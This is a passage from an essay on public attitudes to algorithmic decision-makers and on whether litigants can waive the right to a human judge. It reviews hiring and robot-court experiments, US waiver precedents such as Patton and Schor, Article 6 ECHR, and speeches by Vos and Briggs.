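People resist the machine about as much when one condition is missing as when both are. A court that proved its machine more accurate than its judges should therefore expect little change in attitude among people who think their case needs individual attention. In the dispute over the kitchen tiles, the builder may think the case is about invoices and photographs, while the client thinks it is about how this builder treated this customer. They would then belong in different rows of the table for the same case.

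The researchers also found that whether a task was analytical or emotional did not predict when people would favour AI.

One weakness of the framework is that groups of coders, rather than the participants, rated each kind of task for capability and personal treatment, and they did so afterwards. The analysis therefore shows that people tend to prefer AI for tasks that other people consider suitable for it, but it doesn't show what the participants themselves were thinking. The newest study in the collection dates from 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, so the results mostly concern robots, scoring rules and unnamed "algorithms". A language model that can answer questions about a case and write out its reasons might seem more capable, more personal, or both.

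In the meta-analysis, people viewed AI more favourably when each participant judged only the machine or only the human than when each judged both, and more favourably in their attitudes than in their behaviour. Choosing a decision-maker means comparing two options and then acting, so surveys of attitudes may overstate how many people would choose the machine. This is only a tendency across studies, and people do sometimes choose the machine. When Logg and colleagues let 52 people pick an adviser for the weight-guessing task, 39 picked the algorithm.

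Other syntheses give somewhat different totals. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 results from 76,142 people over two decades of consumer research and found a mild average aversion of −0.21. They argue that this resistance depends heavily on context, is changing fast and often results from how researchers study it. The average deserves little attention because it depends on which tasks researchers chose. If they had run more experiments on sales forecasts and fewer on medical advice, the average would presumably have been higher. *From Tools to Agents*, which covers 287 results and over 119,000 people, also lists capability among the features of AI that affect acceptance.

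If beliefs about capability matter this much, attitudes could shift quickly as people learn what newer systems can do. But this would help satisfy only one of the two conditions, and the experiments on moral and legal decisions suggest the other is harder to meet.

### Moral decisions and robot judges

Bigman and Gray's *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018) reports nine experiments on driving, parole, medicine and war. In the simplest, about 240 people read that driving sometimes involves life-and-death decisions, and that either a human driver or an autonomous computer program would make them in a new car model. They rated how permissible this was on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 4.33 for the human and 2.80 for the program. The difference (d = 1.60) is more than three times the average aversion in the meta-analysis.

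Some of this aversion must come from familiarity. Human drivers already make these decisions every day, so approving of them means approving of ordinary traffic. But the aversion also appeared in the medical and military experiments, even when participants learned that the decision had turned out well, so it is hard to explain as fear of bad results alone. Bigman and Gray think people expect a moral decision-maker to have a complete mind, one that can both think and feel, which machines seem to lack.

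The researchers also tried to reduce the aversion. Limiting the machine to advice, with a human making the final decision, helped. Stressing the machine's expertise also helped, but only when they made its advantage over the human very plain. Describing a machine as more able to feel did not help.

It is unclear how far these results apply to courts, because a judge's work is partly moral and partly a matter of finding facts and applying rules. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2021) asked 1,710 Americans about legal decisions directly. They read about a man called John who wanted a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail on a drug charge, or a light sentence for manslaughter. John lost every time. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John got a hearing, and whether he could work out from the decision how much each factor had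 counted. In the machine hearings, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words for the algorithm.

Participants then rated how fair the procedure was, from 1 to 7, and the algorithm scored 0.47 points lower than the human. This gap did not differ reliably between the refund, the bail decision and the sentence, which is surprising, since people might mind a machine much more when ten years in prison depend on it. In a second experiment, with 5,086 people and only the bail case, the gap was 0.58.

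The type of case affected perceived fairness more than the type of judge did. In the first experiment, the estimated score was about 3.6 for a human arbitrator in the camera dispute and about 4.4 for a machine sentencing someone for manslaughter. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may regard public courts as fairer than private arbitration, but participants may simply have thought that John deserved his refund. Either way, the result is a reason not to treat a human arbitrator as the standard of perceived fairness in small commercial disputes.

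A hearing and an understandable decision each raised fairness ratings by about 0.3 points, so participants saw some value in a hearing even before a machine. Chen and colleagues conclude that courts could offset the fairness gap by offering more procedure before a machine than before a human. Their data support this in one comparison, where a machine that offered both a hearing and an understandable decision scored about as well as a human who offered neither.

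A machine that offers a hearing and a usable explanation doesn't close the gap with a human judge who offers both. In the larger experiment, a hearing raised the human's score by about 0.36 and the machine's by about 0.23. The difference may be due to chance, but it doesn't favour the machine. Improving the machine's procedure to offset its disadvantage is therefore most promising where the human procedure is poor, as when an overworked official decides without a hearing and gives no usable explanation. It would help much less where a litigant would otherwise get a hearing before a careful judge.

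Chen and colleagues also examined the reasons for the gap. Participants estimated how accurate the judge was and rated how thorough it was, how well it understood John and whether John would have felt heard. Beliefs about accuracy accounted for about 29% of the gap and beliefs about thoroughness for 27%, compared with 12% for understanding and 2% for having a voice. The descriptions had called both the human and the algorithm highly accurate, so many participants evidently did not simply accept the claim about the algorithm. If the percentages are right, better evidence of accuracy could close much of the gap. But the researchers could not assign beliefs at random, and they acknowledge that the percentages depend on a strong assumption that nobody can verify.

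A more recent experiment gives reason for doubt. In Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, 1,919 American job seekers chose between pairs of imaginary hiring systems. Each description stated what share of qualified applicants the system wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%) and, independently, whether the AI decided alone or a human made the final decision. Having a human make the final decision raised the chance that people chose a system by 27 percentage points. Cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% raised it by 28.5 points, a statistically indistinguishable effect.

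Participants in this study saw an error rate and still wanted a human. Some may not have believed the figure, but it would take a lot of disbelief to produce an effect this large. The right to have a human review a rejection was also worth about 16 points, and its value did not grow as wrongful rejections became more common. If people wanted the appeal only to correct errors, they should have valued it more when there were more errors. They seem to want it partly for its own sake, or at least without calculating how often they would need it.

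### What the experiments can tell a policymaker

Few of these experiments put anyone in the builder's position. Logg and colleagues measured how far people moved towards advice they could ignore, and Dietvorst and colleagues measured whether people would bet a few dollars on a forecast about somebody else. Readers in the robot court experiments judged what happened to John and had nothing to lose themselves. Even the job seekers, who pictured their own applications, were choosing between systems that did not exist. There is separate evidence on what people choose when their own case is at stake.

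Within those limits, the results are useful for designing a scheme. People's willingness to use a machine changes with small features of the offer, such as whether they can adjust the output, whether they have heard about its errors and what sort of human they are comparing it with. An organisation can therefore get more people to choose the machine without improving it. High take-up shows that the offer was attractive, but a regulator would need to see the offer before treating take-up as approval.

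Perceptions of fairness should carry some weight in policy even when they are mistaken. Chen and colleagues point to research suggesting that people obey the law partly because they regard its procedures as fair, so compliance might fall if a court switched to a more accurate but less trusted machine. They also see a danger in taking this too far, since a court might raise its fairness ratings by holding long machine hearings that never change a result or by giving reassuring but false explanations.

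People's preferences for or against algorithms don't establish who decides better. The participants who abandoned the better forecaster misjudged it, and the 70 national security professionals in the last experiment by Logg and colleagues arguably made a similar mistake. They gave little weight to advice from any source, and when the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than those of ordinary participants. People can also trust an algorithm without good reason. Those who moved further towards 163 pounds because of the word "algorithm" knew nothing about how good the algorithm was, and would presumably have moved just as far towards a plausible but inaccurate figure.

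In the previous section's example of two groups, people who chose by tossing a coin did worse on average than if everyone had gone to the machine. A general preference for human judgment is no better than a coin toss if it is unrelated to which decider would serve a person better. If 53% of each group chose the human because of such a preference, the same share as in the airline experiment where people could not alter the model, about 70.9% of valid claims would succeed.

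That is slightly better than sending everyone to a human and slightly worse than sending everyone to the machine, and no other split of this kind can raise the figure above the machine's 72%. A court could learn from a survey that half its litigants like algorithms without learning whether those litigants would do better with one.

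## Who picks the machine when their own case is at stake?

In the spring of 2025, about 13,000 applicants for call-centre jobs in the Philippines chose whether a human or a computer would interview them, and 78% picked the computer. The jobs were real and paid roughly 280 to 435 dollars a month, so the applicants had much more at stake than people who bet a few dollars on a forecast.

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, ran an experiment with PSG Global Solutions, a company that recruits customer service staff for large American and European firms. They randomly divided 67,056 eligible applications into three groups. Recruiters interviewed one group, an AI voice agent interviewed another, and applicants in the third could choose between them. The voice agent, a language model connected to speech software, spoke to applicants by phone, used the same question guide as the recruiters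 and said at the start that it was an AI. Applicants then took a test of English and reasoning.

A human recruiter made every hiring decision after reviewing the recording, the transcript and the test results, and the voice agent told applicants so. Applicants were therefore choosing a machine to question them, not to decide whether to hire them.

Of the applicants who had to use the AI, 9.73% received a job offer, compared with 8.70% of those who had to see a recruiter. That is a 12% rise, or about one more offer per hundred applicants. A larger share also took the job and stayed at least a month (5.42% against 4.62%), so the extra offers don't seem to have gone to unsuitable people. In a 2026 revision of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel also found no decline in new hires' productivity.

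The voice agent seems to have helped partly by being thorough. It covered 6.8 of the guide's 14 topics on average, while recruiters covered 5.5 and cut more interviews short. In a survey of the company's recruiters, 61% expected AI interviews to be worse and only 15% expected them to lead to more offers. The applicants had no better evidence than the recruiters, yet most chose the AI interview, which gave them slightly better odds of an offer.

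Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post at the company after the study ended. The company supplied the data but had no role in the analysis.

### Who asks and who decides

The American job seekers in the previous section strongly preferred hiring systems where a human made the final decision. The Philippine result is consistent with this, because a human made the decision there regardless of what the applicants chose. Many people may be willing to answer a machine's questions as long as a person judges the answers.

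People may prefer a system that involves a human even if that human does little. Wang and colleagues found that job seekers were 28.7 percentage points more likely to choose a system when the AI only made suggestions and a human decided than when the AI decided alone. The increase was 25.7 points when the AI screened applicants first and a human decided among those who passed. Under this second arrangement, no human sees the applications that the AI rejects, so having a human at the end doesn't help a qualified person whom the AI wrongly screens out. Yet the small difference in preference between the two arrangements did not grow when wrongful rejections became more common.

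The job seekers did not value a right of appeal more when a system made more mistakes. The same was true of the right to ask for a human from the start, worth about 13 points, and an independent bias audit, worth about 7. Neither value changed by as much as five points when wrongful rejections rose from 10% to 30%. The value of a human decision, if anything, fell, from 28.5 points at the lowest error rate to 23.9 at the highest.

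One explanation is that people want the respect a human decision conveys, however accurate the system is. Another is that they care about correcting mistakes, but doubt that an employer with a bad system will run a good appeal. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also presented every safeguard as having no drawbacks, whereas a real applicant might have to wait for a human.

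Other studies of applicants are less favourable to machines. *Applicants' Fairness Perceptions of Algorithm-Driven Hiring Procedures* reports four online studies in which people playing applicants rated hiring by algorithm as less fair than hiring by humans, whether or not an algorithm helped the humans. They did so even when the outcome favoured them.

*AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation* reports a field experiment with 4,562 job seekers. Participation was about a quarter lower among those told that AI would match them with employers than among those told that a human would, or not told who would. A count of who chose the machine leaves out people who stay away. The Philippine applicants were offered the choice in their interview invitation, after they had applied. An employer that advertised its AI interviewer in advance might lose the most reluctant people before they applied,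 and then report even higher uptake among the rest.

### Expecting less bias

People who fear prejudice from human recruiters have a reason to choose the machine. In a survey from the Philippine experiment, 3.3% of applicants interviewed by the AI said they felt discriminated against because of their gender, compared with 6.0% of those interviewed by a recruiter. But only 14% of the people the company invited completed the survey, and it covered how they felt after an interview, not why they would choose an AI or a human interviewer.

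Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler (2022), in *Aversion to Hiring Algorithms*, tested the motive more directly. They recruited 744 Americans online as "workers", who solved visual puzzles, counted zeros in grids and then did a "job" that combined the two tasks. Each worker competed against another for a hiring bonus of 50 pence. Workers chose whether an algorithm or a participant playing a manager would pick the winner. Either one would have the workers' gender and their scores on the first two tasks.

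The algorithm was the choice of 47% of the workers. In another group, whose members knew that the algorithm ignored gender, 59% chose it.

The researchers also asked workers how many men they expected each decider to hire. If a woman expected the algorithm to hire ten fewer men per hundred than the managers would, she was about 8 percentage points more likely to choose it than a woman who expected no difference. Men with the same expectation were less likely to choose the algorithm, but the effect was about half as large. People tend to choose the machine when they expect human prejudice to hurt them and the human when they expect it to help. When two people compete for one job, a right to choose the decider is partly a right to choose the more favourable bias, which hurts the other person's chances.

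The workers' expectations were also badly wrong. On average they thought managers would hire 56 men per hundred and the algorithm 52. In fact managers hired 44 and the algorithm 15. The algorithm had learned that women did better at the job than men with the same earlier scores, and it predicted each worker's result with this formula:

job score = 0.33 × puzzle score + 0.39 × counting score − 0.35 (if male) + 2.6

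If a man solved one more puzzle than a woman and counted equally well, the algorithm gave him 0.33 points for the puzzle and deducted 0.35 for being male, so it hired the woman. The researchers had chosen pairs with similar scores, so the deduction decided the outcome far more often. With random pairs, the algorithm would have hired about 53% women. The algorithm still picked the better worker 67% of the time, compared with 56% for the managers.

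A third group saw the formula, with an explanation in words, before choosing. In this group, 51% picked the algorithm, which is statistically indistinguishable from 47%, and men did not turn away from it more than women did. Seeing the full formula changed few people's choices, although learning that the algorithm ignored gender changed many. A law that relies on explanation to protect people who choose a machine should therefore require a test of whether they can use the explanation.

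### Expecting a better result

Some people choose the machine because they think they will do well. In the experiment by Dargnies and colleagues, workers who rated their performance ten places higher out of a hundred were about 3 percentage points more likely to pick the algorithm. Their actual scores did not predict their choice.

Fumagalli, Rezaei and Salomons (2022), in *OK Computer*, measured how much online workers would pay for a human or an algorithmic recruiter, and tested how information about their own performance affected the choice. Workers who had done better than others preferred the algorithm, and those who had done worse preferred the human. Workers thought human recruiters made more errors and gave more weight to personal characteristics, while the algorithm gave more weight to performance. The study also found suggestive evidence that beliefs about gender bias affected the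 choice.

These preferences make sense if the beliefs are right. A noisy decider sometimes rejects the best candidate and sometimes hires a poor one, so strong candidates lose from the noise and weak ones gain. Likewise, if the builder and the client from the first section both believe the machine is more accurate, the one with the better case should want it and the other should refuse. Refusing would then be weak evidence of a worse case, though the client might also refuse just to delay payment.

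In the Philippines, the pattern was reversed. Applicants who chose the AI interviewer scored lower than those who chose a recruiter on both the language test (3.14 against 3.37 out of 6) and the reasoning test (47.5 against 49.8 out of 100). This may be because the AI only asked questions, so strong applicants had no reason to expect it to reward merit better than a recruiter would. The differences are small, and because applicants took the tests after the interview, some of the gap may come from who dropped out before the tests.

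People are not very good at judging which decider will serve them better. Dargnies and colleagues simulated many pairings for each worker and found that only 50.5% had chosen the decider more likely to hire them, about what chance would produce, even though the workers had just finished the tasks and knew which facts the decider would use. In the earlier example of two groups with valid claims, free choice beat sending everyone to the machine only if more than 60% of people picked the decider that was better for them.

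### Wanting speed or privacy

Convenience probably explains much of why 78% of applicants chose the voice agent, which was available at any hour, including as soon as the invitation arrived. Among applicants the company contacted remotely, 82% chose it. Among those who had come to a recruitment site in person, and so had less to gain from flexible scheduling, 69% still did. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* mentions two other reasons the researchers suggested, a belief that the AI was fairer or more objective and a more standardised interview.

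The voice agent sped up the first interview but not the whole process. For remote applicants who were later hired, the median time from application to first interview contact was 0.32 days with the AI and 0.51 days with a recruiter. But the decision then took a median of 6.69 days after an AI interview and 2.58 days after a human one, because recruiters were slower to review conversations they had not held themselves. The median time from application to first day at work was 22 days with the AI and 19 with a recruiter. That difference is only marginally significant, but applicants who chose the AI to get a faster answer probably didn't get one. When a machine collects evidence for a busy human to review, the wait can move to a later stage.

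People may care more about speed than about who decides. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which rejected borrowers gave more weight to the type and speed of a review than to who conducted it.

There is much less evidence on privacy. Someone who is embarrassed about their English, their debts or an illness might prefer to talk to a machine. But in the Philippines a recruiter could listen to the recording afterwards, so applicants gained little privacy beyond not having to face them. In the survey, applicants rated the two kinds of interview about equally stressful and equally comfortable, and found the AI less natural. The field experiment did not test privacy as a motive, and a clinic or a debt adviser would be a better place to study it.

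### Uptake and informed choice

An employer or a court might point to 78% uptake as proof that people had made an informed choice. Suppose the machine is the better option for a share q of people. A share k know which option is better for them and choose it, and the rest pick the machine with probability m, perhaps because it is quicker. Then:

uptake = kq + (1 − k)m

The share of people who pick the machine doesn't show how many chose correctly. If everyone knows which decision-maker is better for them, and the machine is better for 78%, then 78% will pick it and everyone will have chosen correctly. But 78% might also pick it for convenience when nobody knows which is better for them. If the machine is in fact better for only half of them, then half will have chosen wrongly.

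The Philippine applicants could not have known their odds, because the experiment had not yet measured them. How the company presented the choice may also have influenced them. If applicants did not choose in time, the voice agent called them, explained how it worked and asked them to choose. The company did this because most applicants had experience with human recruiters and none with an AI one. The call was a reasonable way to inform people, but it meant some of them chose while talking to the AI, which was one of the two options.

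People can choose the machine without approving of it. Among survey respondents who thought AI would affect them badly at work, 65% still chose the AI interviewer, compared with 77% of those who expected AI to help them. Dargnies and colleagues cite another experiment, on redistributing money, in which over 60% of participants preferred an algorithm to a human decision-maker, although people viewed the humans' decisions more favourably.

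The choice also affected how recruiters weighed applicants' scores, which applicants could hardly have foreseen. At the walk-in sites, recruiters deciding on offers gave the interview score 30 to 50% less weight after an AI interview, depending on what the researchers controlled for, and gave the language test about 20 to 25% more. Someone who interviewed well but tested badly therefore had a reason to prefer a human interviewer, yet the people who chose the AI tended to have lower test scores. They may still have chosen well, since AI interviews led to more offers on average.

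Finally, an employer may treat the choice as evidence about the applicant. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model that Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi built from the same experiment. If firms ignore which interviewer people choose, applicants gain and firms lose, because people pick whichever interviewer makes them look better. If firms use the choice without telling applicants, they hire more accurately, and strong applicants gain while weak ones lose. When both sides know the choice counts, weak applicants are still worse off than if the firm had assigned interviewers at random.

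These are a model's predictions, and recruiters in the experiment could not always act on the choice because they could not see whether remote applicants had chosen their interviewer. At the walk-in sites, they asked the applicants. Still, informed consent should include knowing who will see the choice and what they may infer from it. In the dispute over the kitchen tiles, an arbitrator who learned that the client had refused the quicker procedure might suspect a weak defence, and a client who expected that suspicion would be less free to refuse.

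## Can a litigant waive the right to a human judge?

A job applicant who lets a voice agent ask the interview questions gives up little, because a recruiter still decides, but a litigant who lets a machine give judgment would give up something that constitutions and human rights treaties protect. Courts have long allowed people to waive such protections on certain conditions, and those conditions are the best guide to whether anyone could agree to a machine judge. They are a limited guide, though, because the precedents all involve people who exchanged one human decision-maker for another.

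### Giving up a jury

In *Patton v. United States* (1930), a juror fell ill during the trial of several men for conspiring to bribe a federal prohibition agent. Both sides agreed to continue with eleven jurors. After the jury convicted them, the men argued that nobody could validly give up a jury of twelve. The US Supreme Court saw no real difference between giving up one juror and giving up all of them, and held that an accused person could do either, even on a serious charge.

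The Court required that the accused consent expressly and intelligently, that the prosecution also consent, and that the trial judge approve the waiver after properly weighing it. Annenberg Classroom's *Defendants Can Give Up The Right To A Jury Trial* describes an intelligent choice as one made with an understanding of what one is giving up. It adds that the prosecution and the judge must agree in the federal courts and in some state courts, which implies that elsewhere the accused can choose alone.

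In *Singer v. United States* (1965), a defendant wanted a judge to try him without a jury, but the prosecution refused. He argued that the Constitution entitled him to waive a jury without the prosecution's consent. The Supreme Court disagreed because the Constitution guarantees a jury trial, and a defendant who is refused a trial without a jury still receives that.

The same reasoning would defeat a litigant's demand for a machine. Even if the builder from the first section can waive a human judge, the court need not supply a program, and the client can insist on the judge. Being able to give up a right does not create a right to the alternative, so Lobel's proposed right to demand a machine would have to come from new legislation.

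### Giving up a judge with tenure

Civil cases offer a closer parallel, because the parties can give up a particular kind of judge. Article III of the United States Constitution protects federal judges' salaries and lets them serve for life during good behaviour, so that they can safely rule against the government. But much federal work goes to officials without these protections. Under 28 U.S.C. 636(c), the parties to a civil case can agree to have a magistrate judge, whom the district judges appoint for a fixed term, try the case and enter judgment.

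The Supreme Court explained what such consent can achieve in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Schor* (1986). Schor complained to a federal agency about his broker, and the broker counterclaimed for money Schor owed. Schor wanted the agency to decide both claims, but after he lost, he objected that only an Article III judge could decide the broker's.

In CFTC v. Schor (1986), the Supreme Court held that Article III gives each litigant a personal right to an independent judge, which Schor had waived by choosing to bring his claim to the agency. The Court said Article III also protects the courts from losing their work to bodies that Congress or the president can control more easily. Litigants can't waive that protection, because it doesn't belong to them. Schor still lost, because the agency handled only a narrow class of disputes and the courts could review its decisions.

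*Wellness International Network v. Sharif* (2015) applied the same distinction to bankruptcy judges, who also lack life tenure. The Court allowed them to decide certain claims that would otherwise need an Article III judge, if the parties knowingly and voluntarily consented. The majority thought this did not threaten the courts, because Article III judges appoint the bankruptcy judges, can remove them and can take a case back. Chief Justice Roberts dissented, arguing that private parties could not authorise, by consent, a transfer of judicial power that the Constitution forbids.

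### A machine ruling on a small claim

Suppose the builder takes the dispute over the tiles to court, where a program can read the file and give judgment the same day. The cases suggest four conditions for a valid waiver.

Both parties would have to know what they were agreeing to. People who waive a jury know roughly what a judge is, but hardly anyone knows how a program would handle an argument about crooked tiles. Vos (2026), in the *John Lehane Memorial Lecture* discussed in the first section, pointed out that most countries have neither built dedicated language models for judging nor tested them for reliability and bias. Until somebody does, a court can tell the builder that the program is fast but not whether it judges well. The builder might be happy to go ahead anyway, but a court applying *Patton* could fairly doubt that the choice was an intelligent one.

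Litigants would also have to agree voluntarily. A high fee or a long wait for a human judge might make the choice unfree, as a later section discusses. Under *Wellness*, a party can consent through conduct, without signing anything, so long as the consent is knowing and voluntary. That may be reasonable for a party whose lawyer carries on before a bankruptcy judge without objecting, but a litigant who doesn't answer a letter about the court's new program may not have opened it. If a court treated silence as consent, an opt-in scheme would assign a machine by default to the people least likely to read their post. The express consent that *Patton* required in criminal trials looks like the better rule here.

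Both sides would have to agree, since the ruling binds both. This is the veto described in the first section, and the client may use it just to delay payment. A legislature could deal with that by charging interest on the debt or penalising delay directly, without taking away the client's right to a judge.

The last condition, that the courts keep control, is the hardest to satisfy. Sending one dispute over tiles to the program takes nothing important away from the judges, but if nearly every small claim went there, they would lose a whole class of cases, even though each pair of litigants had agreed.

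Control can't mean that a judge redoes every case. If a judge spent half an hour checking each of 1,000 machine rulings, the work would take 500 hours, or more than twelve 40-hour weeks. At five minutes each it would take about 83 hours, but five minutes isn't enough time to read a building contract and a year of emails.

American district judges control magistrate judges without checking every ruling. They choose the magistrate judges, can decline to reappoint them, and can take back a case for good reason. Judges could control a machine in a similar way by choosing and testing the program, sampling its rulings, withdrawing unsuitable cases and switching it off if it performs badly. A court that rents its program from a technology company might struggle to do this, because the company could change the model without asking, in effect replacing the decision-maker the court had chosen.

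Under these conditions, the builder and the client could probably waive their personal right in a case like this one, once somebody had tested the program. But they could not create the machine court themselves. A legislature would have to set it up first, as Congress set up the magistrate judges, the agency and the bankruptcy judges before anybody consented to them.

### Is a machine a "tribunal"?

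In Europe, the answer depends on Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which gives everyone the right to a fair, public and reasonably prompt hearing by an "independent and impartial tribunal established by law". The European Court of Human Rights allows people to waive Article 6 rights if they do so unequivocally and the waiver doesn't conflict with an important public interest.

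Lawyers disagree about whether a machine could be a "tribunal" under Article 6. If it could, a parliament might send every small claim to a program, and litigants could not object under that article merely because no human had decided their case. If it could not, a machine ruling would need the litigant's waiver, and anyone who refused would keep a human judge. People who want litigants to have a choice should therefore prefer the reading that excludes machines, as long as the courts accept waivers.

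Vos (2025), in *Keynote speech by the Master of the Rolls*, gave the fullest argument that a machine is not a tribunal under Article 6. He argued that a machine can only imitate independence because its training determines its responses, though he conceded that people are products of their upbringing too. For him the crucial difference was that machines have no emotions and cannot show mercy or sympathy. He concluded that a machine probably doesn't qualify, though he could see both sides.

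The point about emotion doesn't fit the text well, because "independent and impartial" normally means free from pressure and favouritism, and a judge's sympathies can work against that. In the experiments by Posner and Saran, the judges were the ones who seemed to respond to a sympathetic defendant. Mercy may be a good reason to want a human judge, but it is hard to read "impartial" as requiring it.

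Vos made other points in the same speech that fit the text better. Outsiders can track a machine's results but will find it increasingly hard to check its method, and they may not know how its makers trained it or what they did to limit bias. A litigant suing the government could reasonably ask whether a program that the government bought and configured is independent of it. Under this argument, a program might still qualify if the courts controlled it and outsiders could inspect it.

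Vos also suggested that if a machine can't be a tribunal, there may be a breach of Article 6 whenever machine learning informs a judicial decision. That seems too broad, because the problem arises only when the judge stops making the decision. Judges already rely on expert witnesses and assistants who are not tribunals, and are still considered tribunals themselves.

Most lawyers seem to share Vos's view of the word "tribunal". In October 2025 he reported that some think a machine could meet the Article 6 standard "but many more think not". The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, uses very similar words, so the same argument will arise outside Europe. Australia's rule is easier to apply, because its constitution requires a jury for certain federal crimes and Vos found it hard to imagine a machine as a jury.

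Even an unequivocal waiver has to pass the public interest test. A waiver in a single claim about tiles seems unlikely to harm the public, but a large number of waivers might cause two problems that Vos raised. Judges develop the law by deciding cases that have more than one defensible answer, so the law could stop developing if machines decided them all. Two machines might also reach opposite answers, each with convincing reasons. These concerns resemble the ones in *Schor* and might have a similar solution, in which judges keep enough cases, including appeals on disputed points of law, to continue making the rules that the machines apply.

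### How far consent should reach

Vos's opinions on consent changed over about two years. In November 2024, as the Law Gazette reported, he proposed a fundamental right to human oversight of decisions that need empathy or emotional intelligence, though he admitted that such decisions would be hard to define. By May 2025 he had withdrawn his earlier claim that people would never let machines make such decisions. He now accepted that some people might prefer a machine to take the emotion out of a decision about child custody or the end of a life. He recalled that when he debated speed cameras at school, most of his contemporaries thought the public would never tolerate them.

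This concession removes the simplest way of drawing the line. If everyone wanted a human for emotional decisions and a machine for mechanical ones, the law could assign each type of case accordingly. When people differ about the same type of case, there is a reason to let them choose.

Vos's main example of a suitable case is setting damages for a personal injury. In *What a difference a year makes* (2025), he estimated that a machine could work out the figure from earlier cases in a couple of minutes, while a claimant might wait two years for a judge. In August 2026 he added share valuations in disputes between shareholders. Le Club des Juristes, a group of French lawyers, has also recommended considering algorithms for compensation claims.

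Assessing damages suits a machine because there are many past awards to learn from and the answer is a number, which limits how strange a mistake can be. But informed consent is harder to ensure in these cases. The defendant's insurer may have thousands of similar claims and can learn from experience whether the program's awards tend to be high or low, while the injured claimant has only one claim. If the insurer agrees to use the program only for the kinds of injury that the program tends to undervalue, both sides will have consented, but only the insurer will have understood the choice. A court could prevent this by publishing how the program's awards compare with judges' awards for each type of injury, or by making insurers accept or reject the program for all their cases.

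In October 2025 Vos asked whether a convicted person should be able to choose between a machine and a human for sentencing. In *Justice for all, justice for the accused*, Vos (2026) asked more broadly whether people should be able to agree to machine rulings in civil or criminal cases, on procedural steps, in final judgments or on appeal. He didn't answer, but *Patton* suggests that an offender would also need the approval of the prosecution and the court. The prosecution represents the public, which has its own interest in the sentence. An offender who could choose alone would presumably pick the more lenient sentencer.

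In the same speech he proposed the principle that people should have a fundamental right to have other humans determine final outcomes "at least unless they have accepted some other method of determination in advance". "In advance" could mean after the dispute begins but before the ruling, or years earlier in a contract. The difference matters because people rarely read contracts with a future lawsuit in mind.

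In April, Vos (2026) argued in *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary* that people should not have to give up a human judge without fully informed consent, careful debate and legislation. He also thought human judges would surely still be needed for final appeals about basic rights. He treated courts differently from other institutions because they are the last resort. If a government computer miscalculates a pension, the pensioner can go to court, but there is nowhere to go after that.

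That reason is strong for final rulings and weaker for first ones. If either side can appeal a machine ruling to a human judge, the ruling is no longer the last resort and is closer to the pension decision. Vos himself made a similar point in 2025, when he said that a right of appeal would make machine damages awards more attractive. It would also make them less final, and finality is part of the builder's reason for using the machine.

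In his April speech, Vos expects courts to use machines at first only where the parties agree, but he also predicts that "acceptance will rapidly become automatic" once people see how much faster and cheaper machines are. Automatic acceptance might reflect justified confidence, like people's trust that a bank's computer can add, or it might equally mean that people agree without thinking, the way they agree to website terms. A high acceptance rate looks the same in both cases, as it did with the job applicants in the Philippines, so courts that rely on consent will need other evidence that litigants understand their choice.

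### The public's choice and the litigant's

In his May 2026 speech *AI and Civil Justice*, Lord Briggs, a Justice of the UK Supreme Court, predicted a "tsunami" of small and medium claims, because people can now use cheap or free AI to draft a claim without a lawyer. AI drafts a claim in seconds, while judges and court staff take far longer just to read it. The pandemic ended the civil courts' annual surplus of about £100 million, and Briggs doubted that taxpayers would pay for many more judges when the criminal courts have a serious backlog of their own.

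Vos had called AI "just a tool". Briggs agreed only up to a point, because he thought using AI as a judge's assistant would not raise productivity nearly enough. That raised the question of whether AI should replace judges in some cases, which he called a "democratic question" that the public must answer because it uses and pays for the courts.

He guessed that the average taxpayer would let a robot decide a small dispute, such as one about a second-hand kettle bought on eBay, but would still want a human if they might lose their liberty, home or access to their children, or face financial ruin. He expected the line between these kinds of case to be hard to define and to move over time.

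Briggs based this guess on discussions he had while reviewing the civil courts ten years earlier, so it is fairly weak evidence of what people want now. The robot court experiment by Chen and colleagues gives some reason to doubt it, since readers did not mind the algorithm noticeably more when the stakes were higher, though people may care more about the stakes in their own cases. A threshold based on the sum in dispute would also ignore how much the sum matters to each party, since 15,000 dollars may be a nuisance to the client but decide whether the builder goes bankrupt.

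The two judges differ on who should choose. Vos wants legislation and the consent of the parties, while Briggs wants the public to decide. A public decision could override a litigant's choice in either direction. Voters might send all small claims to machines, including those of people who want a judge. Most voters will not have a small claim in a given year, so they would save tax by giving up a protection that mainly benefits other people. Voters could also keep human judges for everyone, which would prevent a willing builder and client from using a machine.

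The legislature could combine the two by deciding which types of case may go to a machine and then requiring the consent of both parties in each case. This roughly follows the American arrangement for magistrate judges. It would relieve the courts less than Briggs thinks necessary, because defendants who want delay would refuse.

Briggs also asked whether litigants get the human judge they expected if a program reaches the decision and writes the first draft, and the judge only reviews and signs it. If they don't, they have lost the right without anyone asking them to waive it. He added that judges who mostly review might lose the skill of judging, and with it the ability to review well. He wants complete openness about how far AI assists or replaces judges, and waiver law supports him, because litigants who believe a human is deciding their case can't knowingly waive the right to a human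 judge.

He was more suspicious than Vos of the companies behind the systems. Judges swear an oath and follow professional rules, he said, whereas a few large corporations, mostly American, own the AI platforms and owe the United Kingdom no loyalty. This objection is about who controls the machine, so the litigants' consent does not answer it, but it would no longer apply if the court owned and ran its own program.

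### What courts allow now

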